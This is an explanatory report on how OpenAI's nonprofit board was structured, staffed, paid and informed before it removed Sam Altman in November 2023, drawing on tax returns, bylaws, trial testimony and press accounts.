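# What OpenAI's nonprofit board could see and do before November 2023

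## What the board controlled and what it needed in order to oversee it

A charity, OpenAI, Inc., legally controls OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In the autumn of 2023, the charity's board had six members. Three were inside directors, who also worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, strategy director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group. Three more outside directors had left earlier that year.

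On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Microsoft, the company's main backer, offered Altman a job, and nearly all of the roughly 770 staff threatened to resign. Newsday (2023) reported that the employee revolt had put the whole organisation's future in jeopardy. Within five days Altman had a deal to return as chief executive, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their board seats.

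Since the directors' stated complaint was about candour, it matters what they were in a position to know, and how.

### A charity with a company underneath

Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Elon Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI submitted with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) to California's attorney general, commits it to funding AI research for the public benefit and not for "the private gain of any person". The certificate also bars it from issuing stock, so it has no owners and nobody can buy a controlling share.

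Funding soon became a problem. The founders estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) would cost $10 billion, according to OpenAI's pleading in a lawsuit that Musk later brought (OpenAI, 2025). The board wanted a structure that let supporters invest as well as donate. It chose OpenAI LP, a limited partnership formed in September 2018 and announced in March 2019 (OpenAI, 2019).

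The charity controlled the business as the general partner in a limited partnership. The limited partners were investors and employees, who contributed money or work in return for a share of the profits. Their returns were capped, at 100 times the amount invested for the first investors, and anything above the cap went to the charity. Only a minority of the board could hold a stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the charity's mission.

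By 2023 the group had more layers. The charity's Form 990, the yearly return that US charities file with the tax authority, shows how control ran. According to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year:

- The board governed OpenAI, Inc., the charity.
- OpenAI, Inc. wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, "GP" being short for general partner.
- OpenAI GP LLC controlled the companies that did the research and ran the business, among them OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft held a minority stake.

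Parr's *You Can Separate a For-Profit Company From a Nonprofit* described a charity that owned a holding company, which owned most of the for-profit. The charity exercised its control through a separate company that it also owned. Employees and investors owned parts of the business too, but Fortune (2023), whose reporter had reviewed a map of the corporate structure from late 2022, found that the charity held full governance rights over the holding company.

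The company agreement of Aestas (2023), one of the companies under OpenAI GP LLC, opens with a warning to investors that the duty to the charity's mission comes before any obligation to make a profit, and that there may never be a profit. The charity, which had total assets of $22.7 million at the end of 2023, governed a business with a reported value of $80 billion (BBC, *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*).

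OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business but now holds ordinary shares in it, a stake of about 26 percent at the time of the change.

### The directors answered to one another

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the board. Some nonprofits have voting members who play a similar part. OpenAI's bylaws made the serving directors the charity's only members: joining the board made a person a member, and leaving it ended the membership. (The certificate of incorporation had provided for no members at all, which in practice comes to much the same thing.)

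These members alone could elect a director, remove one with or without cause, set the size of the board and amend the bylaws. They could do any of this without a meeting or notice if enough of them signed a written consent, which took four signatures on a board of six.

The bylaws in the 2017 filing capped the board at seven. Eight people sat on it in March 2019, so the members must have raised the limit by then. The membership rule stayed in place, and OpenAI described it in the same terms in the 2023 return. As a result, the board was "answerable only to itself", according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*.

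State attorneys general supervise charities. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control of the business, it credited talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California (OpenAI, 2025). Neither official had a vote on who sat on the board. Investors had no vote either, but their money gave them influence. In the week of Altman's firing, Fortune (2023) quoted the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who asked what the point of controlling OpenAI would be if everyone quit to join Altman at Microsoft.

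No shareholder was going to complain that the board was too small or too poorly informed and then vote in a better one. If the directors lacked something they needed for oversight, they themselves had to notice and address it.

### What the job required

The most useful public description of a nonprofit director's job, as it bears on OpenAI, comes from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. He testified as Musk's expert on nonprofit governance at the trial of Musk v. Altman in May 2026. He charged $1,500 an hour and said he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case so far, the Piedmont Exedra reported.

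Schizer told the jury that directors must serve a nonprofit with care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. Care means paying attention and becoming properly informed before deciding. Loyalty means putting the charity's interests ahead of one's own. Fidelity means pursuing the mission, as directors of a business pursue profits for its owners. OpenAI's directors had to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, and they could not defend their decisions by pointing to profits that did not serve that purpose.

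He also distinguished overseeing from managing. Officers and employees run the organisation, and the board oversees them. One of the board's most important tasks is to choose the chief executive, judge that person's work, and dismiss them if they are not advancing the mission. OpenAI's bylaws fit this division, since they let the board delegate its powers so long as everything stayed under the board's "ultimate direction".

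None of this is controversial, and the Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft's lawyer cross-examined Schizer on other matters, chiefly his ignorance of AI technology and the great value of the charity's stake in the business. Schizer's criticisms of OpenAI itself deserve more caution. For instance, he said a board could not accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information, but he was answering questions that assumed facts Musk's lawyer had yet to prove.

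Directors who oversee an organisation without managing it learn most of what they know from the people they are supposed to oversee. McCauley made this point about OpenAI in a recorded deposition, which the jury watched on the same day. She said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined the board in 2018, but that the structure needed the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed.

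Board capacity means what a board has to oversee with. It has five parts:

- Members: each director adds a vote, some expertise and another person who might spot a problem, and an empty seat adds nothing.
- Hours: reading papers, questioning executives and following up on their answers all take time, and outside directors usually have other jobs.
- Information: a board cannot question a product launch or a deal that it has not heard about.
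- Knowledge of interests: a director or executive with a conflict of interest, a personal or financial tie that could sway their judgment, may give bad advice, and colleagues can allow for that only if they know of the tie.
- Means of checking: when most information comes from the chief executive, a board needs documents, other executives or outside advisers to find out whether it is true.

Directors could address the first two themselves, by electing colleagues or spending more time on the work. Information and interests are harder, because directors can't ask about something they don't suspect exists. Any judgment about who was at fault for what the board missed depends on which of these was lacking in each case.

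On paper, the outside directors had ample powers. Any two directors could call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice, though the bylaws required only one board meeting a year. As members, directors also had the right under Delaware law to inspect the charity's books and records. The 2023 tax return names Altman as the person who held those books, but that line of the form requires only a name and address, so little can be inferred from it. But the right to inspect records is most useful to directors who already know what to look for.

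### How much there was to oversee

When OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019, it had around 100 employees and said it was concentrating on new AI technologies rather than commercial products. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018. The company began selling developers access to its models, and in November 2022 it launched ChatGPT, which OpenAI said drew users "on an unprecedented scale". GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Microsoft invested another $10 billion that year, and Fortune put the total it had provided since 2019 at $13 billion.

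By November 2023, the company had about 770 employees, nearly eight times as many as when the partnership was announced. According to Parr, its revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year. The board had shrunk from eight members to six.

The change in the kind of work the board oversaw is more informative than those two numbers, because nobody expects a board to grow in step with the payroll. In 2019 the board oversaw a research laboratory with no significant product. Four years later it had to follow a widely used consumer product, a series of decisions about which models were safe to release, and a commercial partner with billions of dollars at stake. Each of these produced events that a director might need to hear about within days.

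### The evidence, and who is giving it

Almost everyone who has described this board from the inside has something riding on the description.

The tax returns are the best source for who sat on the board and when. Altman signed the 2023 return under penalty of perjury in November 2024. Its dates still need some care, because it lists him as director and chief executive through 19 November 2023, two days after the board announced his removal. A Form 990 is also weaker evidence of practice than of policy, since a charity can truthfully report that it has a conflict-of-interest policy even if it has never identified a conflict under it.

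Toner and McCauley have given interviews as well as testimony. They know first-hand what information reached the outside directors, but they also have to defend their decision to fire Altman, which was reversed within days and lost them their seats. OpenAI's replies come from a company that Altman still runs, and lawyers defending him wrote its court filings. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for the new board and concluded that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but no written report, so outsiders cannot weigh the evidence behind that conclusion.

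Of these sources, only the trial produced sworn answers under cross-examination, together with private messages and emails. The parties were also rivals. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left its board in February 2018 and founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of aiding and abetting. His lawyers had good reason to put the former directors' harshest words about Altman before the jury. Altman told the jury that there had been "a breakdown of trust" with the board but that he had not been trying to deceive it, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse.

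On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the legal time limits of two to three years had run out. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict did not settle whether Altman misled the board, because it rested on a finding that Musk had sued too late. A verdict on the merits might not have settled it either. Musk's case was about what OpenAI owed to its charitable purpose and to him as a donor, and the jury could have decided for either side without ruling on what Altman had told his fellow directors.

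## How the board fell from nine members to six

OpenAI's board was at its largest at the start of 2023, with nine directors, six of them outsiders. Three of the outsiders left in the first half of that year, and nobody replaced them. The remaining six directors were still on the board when the dispute over Altman reached a crisis in November.

Directors had left before, but the board had usually found someone new within months. The puzzle in 2023 is why it didn't.

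### Membership from 2016 to 2023

The table draws on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, which collects the charity's yearly returns. A return lists everyone who served at any point in the year, so it can list more people than served at any one time.

| Year | Directors listed | New to the board | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Chris Clark | |
| 2017 | 6 | Greg Brockman, Holden Karnofsky, Ilya Sutskever | Clark, by early 2018 |
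| 2018 | 8 | Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Sue Yoon | Musk |
| 2019 | 8 | Reid Hoffman | Yoon |
| 2020 | 8 | Shivon Zilis | |
| 2021 | 10 | Will Hurd, Helen Toner | Karnofsky |
| 2022 | 9 | | |
| 2023 | 11 | Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers | Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd by 31 May; Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner in November |

Some of the table's entries are uncertain. Until 2021 the returns list Sutskever as "Research Dir.", a job title that doesn't show whether he had a board seat. The table counts him as a director from 2017, as does Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, an essay written from filings and archived web pages the day after Altman's firing.

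OpenAI named Zilis as a director when it announced its partnership in March 2019, but its website that same day and its tax return for that year listed Yoon instead. Either way, the board had eight directors.

The returns list nine directors for 2022 and put all three departures in 2023. This contradicts The Economist, which wrote in November 2023 that the board had been "down to six" the year before.

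Musk resigned on 21 February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that he wanted to avoid a potential conflict of interest. Journalists later reported that he had proposed taking over and that the others had refused. His exit left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky as the four directors. OpenAI said it meant to add another soon, and D'Angelo joined on 24 April. McCauley and Yoon also joined that year, making the board larger than it had been before Musk left.

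Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, joined the board in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. According to Loeber, he resigned in the autumn of 2021 over a potential conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competing AI company. Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board on 8 September. Between October and November, OpenAI removed Karnofsky from the list of directors on its website and added Toner.

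Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked Toner to take his seat. Karnofsky may well have suggested her, but under the bylaws only the members could elect directors, so a majority of the board must have agreed. In 2021 the directors could still agree on a successor when a colleague left because of ties to a rival.

### The three departures of 2023

In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI reported that Hoffman served until 6 February, Zilis until 25 February and Hurd until 31 May. Press reports dated all three exits later. Hoffman announced his in March, and the technology site The Information reported Zilis's that month. Bloomberg Law reported Hurd's on 13 July in *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023).

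OpenAI's return is the better guide because it gives the date each person's service ended, while the newspapers gave the date the departure became news. By the return's dates, the board had been down to six members for five and a half months when it removed Altman, compared with about four months by the press dates. Hoffman's seat had been empty for more than nine months.

Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and venture capital investor, said he was stepping down voluntarily to avoid the appearance of a conflict, since he had also co-founded Inflection AI, which makes a rival chatbot. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) gave a different account, citing people familiar with the matter who said Altman had asked him to leave and was adamant about it. One of them said Hoffman played down his role in Inflection, saying it was mainly to help his co-founder,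 Mustafa Suleyman.

Both accounts can be true, since the conflict may have been real and Altman may have insisted on acting on it. But Semafor's sources were anonymous, and the story came out two days after the firing, when both camps had reasons to talk to reporters. Altman did not respond to the site's questions, and Hoffman declined to comment. If the story is right, Altman persuaded one of the directors who supervised him to leave. He could not have ordered it, because only the members could remove a director.

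Loeber found no stated reason for the departure of Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink. Some commentators thought she left because she had had children with Musk, but Loeber treated this as speculation.

Hurd, a former CIA officer and Republican congressman from Texas, had the clearest reason for leaving. He announced at the end of June that he was running for president, and he cited politics when his departure became public. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation bars the charity from taking part in any candidate's campaign. The ban doesn't cover what directors do in their own time, but a presidential candidate on the board would still have been awkward. Hurd dropped out of the race in October, when his board seat was still empty.

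### Who could reach a majority

The bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017 gave each director one vote. More than half of the directors in office had to be present for a meeting, and a majority of those present could decide. The directors could also act as members by written consent, which required a majority of everyone in office.

The members must later have lifted that text's cap of seven directors, but the majority rule seems to have survived. OpenAI reported no significant change to its governing documents in the 2023 return. Schizer, Musk's expert at the trial, also described the old threshold for dismissing the chief executive as a simple majority of the nonprofit board, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). (Since October 2025 it has taken two-thirds of the business's non-employee directors.)

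With every director voting, the numbers in 2023 ran as follows.

| Period in 2023 | Outside directors | Inside directors | Votes needed | Could the outsiders win alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 6 February | 6 | 3 | 5 | Yes, with one vote to spare |
| 6 to 25 February | 5 | 3 | 5 | Yes, if all agreed |
| 25 February to 31 May | 4 | 3 | 4 | Yes, if all agreed |
| After 31 May | 3 | 3 | 4 | No |

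Hurd's exit ended the outside directors' majority, though Hoffman's has had the most attention. From June onwards, the outside directors needed the support of at least one of the three insiders to act. In November, only Sutskever joined them.

When the board shrank from nine members to six, the number of people needed to make sweeping changes at OpenAI fell only from five to four. The BBC pointed out after the firing that just four people could make such changes.

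Four directors could also have dismissed the chief executive without warning anyone. The bylaws required notice to every director before a meeting, and every director's consent to act without one. But four members could remove the other two directors by signature alone. The four would then have been the whole board, and could have dismissed the chief executive by unanimous consent. The directors may not have done it this way, but the rules on file would have allowed it.

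Semafor suggested that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop Altman's removal, but his vote alone would not have been enough. With Hoffman, the board would have had seven members and a majority would still have been four, so the same four directors could have removed Altman by four votes to three unless Hoffman changed one of their minds. Two of the departed directors voting together could have blocked the removal, because a board of eight needs five votes for a majority. Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed, which is plausible only if that director could have persuaded one of the four.

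### Why the seats stayed empty

Electing a director also took a majority. If the three insiders backed a candidate and the three outsiders did not, the candidate would lose, because the bylaws on file gave nobody a tie-breaking vote. The bylaws called for yearly elections but let directors stay in office until the members elected successors, so a tie left the board unchanged.

A seventh director would have held the deciding vote whenever insiders and outsiders disagreed, including on who should join the board next. Each side therefore had a strong reason to reject any candidate who seemed close to the other.

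Reporting and commentary on the search fit this picture but give little detail. Several people told Semafor that Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before his removal. The report did not name his candidates or whoever objected to them. In an essay written the day after the firing, Loeber wondered whether a deadlocked board had been unable to agree on anyone. A reader replied in the comments that it was a stalemate, citing the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

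The essayist Gwern went further in a comment that the programmer Willison (2023) reposted during the week of the crisis. Gwern argued that the vacancies explain why Altman tried to get Toner off the board in October. Without her, three of the five remaining directors would have been insiders, a majority that could elect a replacement of Altman's choosing and then more directors. In Gwern's view, the directors had failed to agree on new members because they all understood these stakes.

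The arithmetic works if Sutskever voted with Altman and Brockman, but the motive is Gwern's guess. Altman gave another reason for his concern about Toner, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). She had co-written a research paper that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and Altman worried that regulators would see a director's criticism as a sign of deeper trouble.

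Forcing Toner out would have taken four of the six votes, so the three insiders needed one outsider. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had supported removing her, or asking her to leave, "at least at one point". One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Altman told some directors McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley, who would have been the fourth vote, objected to that description of her views. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations". But Bloomberg also reported that, while negotiating his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views.

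The loss of three directors counts against any theory that Altman was carefully managing the board's membership. In *OpenAI #12*, the newsletter writer thezvi counted five of the nine original directors as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever. Altman could have used that majority to elect more allies. Instead, he let three of the five leave without replacing them, which thezvi called "a truly epic level of incompetence".

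The five in that count were presumably Altman, Brockman and the three who left. After Hoffman left, Altman had four sure votes out of eight and needed Sutskever's for a majority. After Zilis left, Altman had three out of seven and still needed Sutskever's. After Hurd left, even Sutskever's support was not enough. So if thezvi's count is right, Altman and Sutskever together could have filled seats at any time until the end of May, and Semafor's "recent months" may mean that Altman began trying in earnest only after it was too late.

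The count is open to question, however. Zilis was an associate of Musk, who was by then at odds with OpenAI, so it isn't obvious that she should be counted as an Altman supporter. Outside directors also don't always vote based on whom they like.

A lack of willing candidates is a less convincing explanation. ProPublica's page shows that the return for 2024 lists nine serving directors again, five of whom joined that year. This is only weak evidence about 2023, since the five joined after the fight over control had ended, but it suggests that OpenAI could find directors once the existing ones agreed on whom they wanted.

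The outside directors could see for themselves, without being told by management, that three seats were empty. After May they could not fill the seats alone, but before then they had enough votes to do so if they voted together. Responsibility for the vacancies therefore falls on the whole board, including Altman, and has little to do with what management disclosed.

### Less experience, and fewer friends of Altman

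The board lost much of its experience in business and government just as its work was growing. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, between Zilis's departure and Hurd's. Of the three members who left, Hoffman knew how technology companies grow, raise money and fall out with their founders. Zilis was an executive at another company developing a difficult technology, and Hurd had worked in Congress and in intelligence.

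Semafor's reporter thought Hoffman in particular should have stayed, arguing that a director with an apparent conflict can be better for a start-up than an inexperienced one. He reasoned that Hoffman had little motive to leak secrets or harm OpenAI, because Inflection's failure would not have materially affected Hoffman's wealth. This probably understates the problem, because even an honest director can have to leave the room whenever the board discusses competitors, and in 2023 the board would have had many reasons to discuss them.

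The board still had some business experience, as D'Angelo ran Quora and had been Facebook's chief technology officer. But according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, and by November it leaned away from the corporate side. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Both also sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Loeber thought this made their votes too predictable for a board of six.

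Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo, wrote in a comment quoted by the BBC that companies of OpenAI's size and consequence mostly have between eight and 15 directors, most of them independent and all with more board experience. The board of January 2023 would have met her standard for size, and two-thirds of its members were outsiders. By June it had fewer than eight members, and outsiders were no longer a majority.

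Sutskever has since agreed, saying in his deposition that the board was inexperienced "in board matters" and that he thought this was why the process had been rushed.

The same deposition shows that the departures also had the opposite effect. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, read Sutskever a sentence from a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article saying that he had been waiting for a moment when the board's dynamics would allow it to replace Altman as chief executive. Sutskever confirmed this, and Eddy asked what dynamics he had been waiting for.

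"That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam," he answered.

He said the moment came after "a sequence of rapid departures from the board for different reasons", though he could not remember exactly who had left. When Eddy asked how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal, he objected to the word "planning": "It was not feasible prior; so I was not planning." He said he had been considering it for "at least a year".

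The idea of challenging Altman dates back to the autumn of 2022 or earlier, when the board still had nine members. Sutskever concluded that Altman's friends were the majority, and Thezvi's later estimate of five out of nine agrees. Judged only by the number of insiders and outsiders, that would have seemed a better time to challenge the chief executive, because the six outside directors had a majority on their own and Sutskever would have made seven.

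Sutskever testified almost two years after the events, while he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. But his account is not obviously self-serving, since it shows that he spent a year considering Altman's removal while serving on the board with him. It also suggests that the larger board might not have been a stronger check on Altman. That board had more people and more expertise, but at least one director with serious complaints believed it would not act on them. In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever took his complaints to the three remaining outside directors, who asked him to compile the evidence.

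## How much time, pay and staff support the directors had

Every outside director had another job, and OpenAI estimated that each spent three hours a week on the charity. Most were unpaid. The charity had almost no employees, so the people who prepared the board's paperwork were mostly paid by the business the board oversaw.

### Three hours a week

A Form 990 gives average weekly hours for each director, split between the charity and its related organisations. In its 2023 return, OpenAI reported three hours for the charity and none for the related companies for each outside director, and five hours for the charity and 35 for the companies for each inside director.

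Three hours a week for each outside director comes to about 156 hours a year, or roughly four working weeks. The six outside directors in January 2023 would have supplied 18 hours a week in total, and the three who remained in June only nine. The inside directors' time on the charity stayed at 15 hours a week. On these figures, the outside directors provided more than half of the board's time at the start of the year and little more than a third by the summer. The inside directors also spent a combined 105 hours a week working in the companies, where they could learn things before the outside directors did.

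Whoever filled in the hours on the return probably entered what each role normally takes, not the hours each person worked. All eight people who served as outside directors that year have the same three hours. They include Hoffman, who served for five weeks, and D'Angelo, who served all year and took part in firing the chief executive, as well as Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined on 29 November. Each inside director's time adds up to exactly 40 hours, as does that of Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for ten days in November.

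The zero for related companies is odd too, because overseeing those companies was most of the board's work. Presumably the three hours cover everything.

The halving of the outsiders' time is more certain than the number of hours. It holds whatever the average was, as long as the directors put in similar amounts of time and those who stayed did not work more to make up for those who left. They may well have worked more, particularly in the autumn, but this can't be determined from the return.

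Zilis testified at trial that in OpenAI's early days, when it had no products, she had offered to advise it for ten hours a week, unpaid, according to Local News Matters. That is more than three times the hours OpenAI later estimated for her as a director, when there was far more to oversee. Advising a laboratory is a different job from sitting on its board, so the comparison can't show how many hours a director needed.

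### Other jobs and board meetings

Of the three outside directors who remained in June, D'Angelo ran Quora, and Fortune (2023) listed McCauley as chief executive of GeoSim Systems. Toner testified that catastrophic risks from AI were the largest part of her work at her Washington research centre. That work prepared her for the board's safety questions but would have helped less with a product launch or a financing.

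The directors who had left were at least as busy. Zilis was director of operations at Neuralink, according to Peterson's *Shivon Zilis, Musk Associate, Leaves OpenAI Board*. She told the jury that she worked 80 to 100 hours a week across Neuralink, Tesla and SpaceX, but it isn't clear how much of that overlapped with her time on OpenAI's board. Hurd was a managing director at the investment bank Allen & Company and a trustee of the German Marshall Fund, according to his *Dedicated to a better America*.

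It is harder to establish how often the directors all met. The bylaws required at least one meeting a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, when OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, asked about the timing of meetings, Sutskever could not remember it exactly but said that "this information can be determined". He was probably right, since OpenAI stated in its 2023 return that it documented board meetings at the time. A count from those minutes would be better evidence of the board's activity than the hours column.

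Sutskever thought Toner and McCauley had each attended board meetings in person "from time to time", though he did not think Toner always had. He believed she lived in Washington for at least part of the period. He recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings. He had not dealt with either woman often in 2023 before his conversation with Toner about Altman's management.

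Eddy's client had an interest in making the directors who fired Altman look remote, and Sutskever's lawyer objected that where they lived was irrelevant. Directors who came to meetings in person only sometimes may also have joined others by video. But Sutskever's evidence suggests that these two outsiders had little everyday contact with him, even though he was the company's chief scientist and sat on the same board. Asked how familiar they were with OpenAI's operations, he said they seemed to have some familiarity but that he found it hard to judge.

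TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a secondhand summary, mentions a six-hour board meeting around the winter of 2022. At the estimated three hours a week, that meeting would have taken two weeks of a director's time, before any reading. Twelve such meetings a year would take 72 hours, less than half of the estimated annual total of 156. The estimate is therefore compatible with a fairly active board and does not prove that the board was negligent.

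### Which directors received money

The 2023 return shows no pay for any of OpenAI's outside directors, who are often described as volunteers, but the return for each of the three previous years shows pay for at least one of them. The table uses the yearly returns collected by ProPublica. A dash means the return did not list the person as a director that year.

| Outside director | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
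|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shivon Zilis | $200,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 | $0 |
| Will Hurd | – | $67,433 | $75,000 | $0 |
| Reid Hoffman | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Adam D'Angelo | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Tasha McCauley | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Holden Karnofsky | $0 | $0 | – | – |
| Helen Toner | – | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Zilis received $375,000 over three years and Hurd $142,433 over two. The charity paid Zilis in 2020. Related companies made all the later payments, so in 2021 and 2022 two of the outside directors received money from the business they supervised.

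The returns don't explain what the money was for. The form's pay columns combine amounts reported for employees and contractors, so a fee for sitting on the board would look the same as a consulting fee. The Local News Matters account of Zilis's testimony doesn't mention the payments.

The payments to Hurd and Zilis look more like a standard director's fee than consulting pay. OpenAI (2021) announced Hurd's appointment on 3 May, so his first payment covers about eight months. Scaled up to a full year, it comes to roughly $101,000, very close to what Zilis received in 2021. Both received the same amount in 2022 and nothing in 2023, which would be unlikely if they were consultants doing separate work. The fee may have been $100,000 a year, with three quarterly payments in 2022 before it ended. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and it doesn't explain the $200,000 Zilis received in 2020.

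If the payment was a fee, it's unclear why only two of the outside directors received it. Hoffman and D'Angelo may not have needed the money, but Toner and Karnofsky worked at nonprofits. They may have declined it, or OpenAI may never have offered it to them.

The pay figures do not show that paid directors gave the board more time. OpenAI's 2023 return lists Zilis and Hurd at the same three hours a week as everyone else, though by then they were no longer receiving money. When they left, the board lost the only two outsiders who had ever received money from OpenAI. The remaining three had served unpaid since they joined, while doing paid work elsewhere.

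### The staff worked for the company

In 2018 the charity spent about $13.2 million on pay, because it still employed most of the researchers. The new partnership then took over the staff, and the charity's payroll shrank to almost nothing. OpenAI reported that the charity had two employees in 2023. They were probably Chris Clark, its secretary and treasurer, and Shear, since the tax return lists only those two as paid by the charity itself.

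Related companies also took over the salary of David Lansky, whom the returns list as general counsel. The charity paid all of it in 2018, but the companies paid most of it in 2019 and all of it in 2020 and 2021. A company's general counsel can still give good advice to the directors of its parent charity. But a director who wanted to ask quietly whether the chief executive had told the board the truth would have been asking someone on the chief executive's side of the organisation.

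Clark's position was similar. A corporate secretary usually handles a board's notices, papers and minutes, and is the closest thing many boards have to staff. OpenAI estimated that Clark spent ten hours a week on the charity and 30 on related companies in 2023. The charity paid him $50,000 and the companies paid him $325,000. He had also been OpenAI's chief operating officer until at least 2020. The board's own officer therefore seems to have been mainly an officer of the business, though none of this suggests that he did anything wrong.

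The charity's spending shows little sign of separate advisers. Its legal fees for all of 2023, including the November crisis, were $7,685, enough for about five hours at the $1,500 an hour that Schizer charged as Musk's expert. The charity spent $152,290 on accounting, $10,375 on conferences and meetings, and nothing on travel or management advice. It reported no contractor who received more than $100,000.

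These figures could understate the help available. Related companies reimbursed the charity for $535,966 of expenses that year, and a company could also have paid a law firm directly for work on the board's behalf. So the outside directors could have had a lawyer, though the accounts make it unlikely that the charity paid much for one.

The board may have tried and failed to get expert help. TBPN Digest reports that the board was deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to hire, but doesn't make clear whether the expert would have joined the staff or the board.

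### Committees and the tax return

The board had at least one committee before 2023. In its 2021 return, OpenAI said that a committee of disinterested directors set executive pay, using data on comparable jobs. In its 2023 return, however, it said that the process for setting the chief executive's pay did not include independent review and approval, and that a related organisation paid or reimbursed his compensation. Related companies had also paid Altman in 2021, so this arrangement doesn't explain the change. The committee may have lapsed, or the people preparing the two returns may have understood the question differently.

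The two returns also describe how each was reviewed. OpenAI's accounting team reviewed the 2021 return with the secretary and the outside tax preparer, and the secretary then presented it to the board "or their designee". An audit committee made up only of independent directors reviewed and approved the 2023 return before it went to the full board.

The second procedure is much stronger, but it is weak evidence about the board that fired Altman. OpenAI did not sign the 2023 return until 13 November 2024, when the board had new members, and the description most naturally refers to what they did with the return that autumn. An audit committee of some kind may have existed earlier, because charities are supposed to explain on the form any change during the year in who oversees their audit, and OpenAI explained none for 2023. However, the 2021 return doesn't mention a committee in its account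 of the review.

Under the 2021 procedure, an officer paid mostly by the company gave the directors the charity's main public disclosure after the staff had finished it. A director with three hours a week could read it and ask questions, but would have needed help to check it against the underlying records, and the board had almost no staff of its own.

The charity could easily have afforded a part-time lawyer or analyst who answered to the outside directors. It began 2023 with about $16.6 million in cash and savings and spent less than $3 million that year, nearly all of it on grants and other charitable programmes. Before June, the outside directors could have approved the hire without any insider's vote.

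## What the outside directors knew about the launch of ChatGPT

The outside directors had no staff of their own, so they relied on Altman for most of their news about the company. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and three people who were outside directors at the time have testified that the board heard nothing about it beforehand. Altman says he remembers this differently.

OpenAI had nine directors when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, ran the company and would have known about its products through their jobs. The complaint concerns the other six: D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Toner and Zilis.

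### How company news reached them

In May 2024 Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that the chief executive was the board's "main conduit" for information about the company. McCauley said much the same in her deposition, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said that by the time of the firing, the directors had little confidence in what they were being told.

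In deposition extracts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner said the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, more than six months before its release. She also described several board discussions about conflicts of interest between that summer and April 2023, and an email that Altman sent to the whole board that April. So the directors were in touch with Altman in the months around the ChatGPT launch, and he could easily reach all of them at once.

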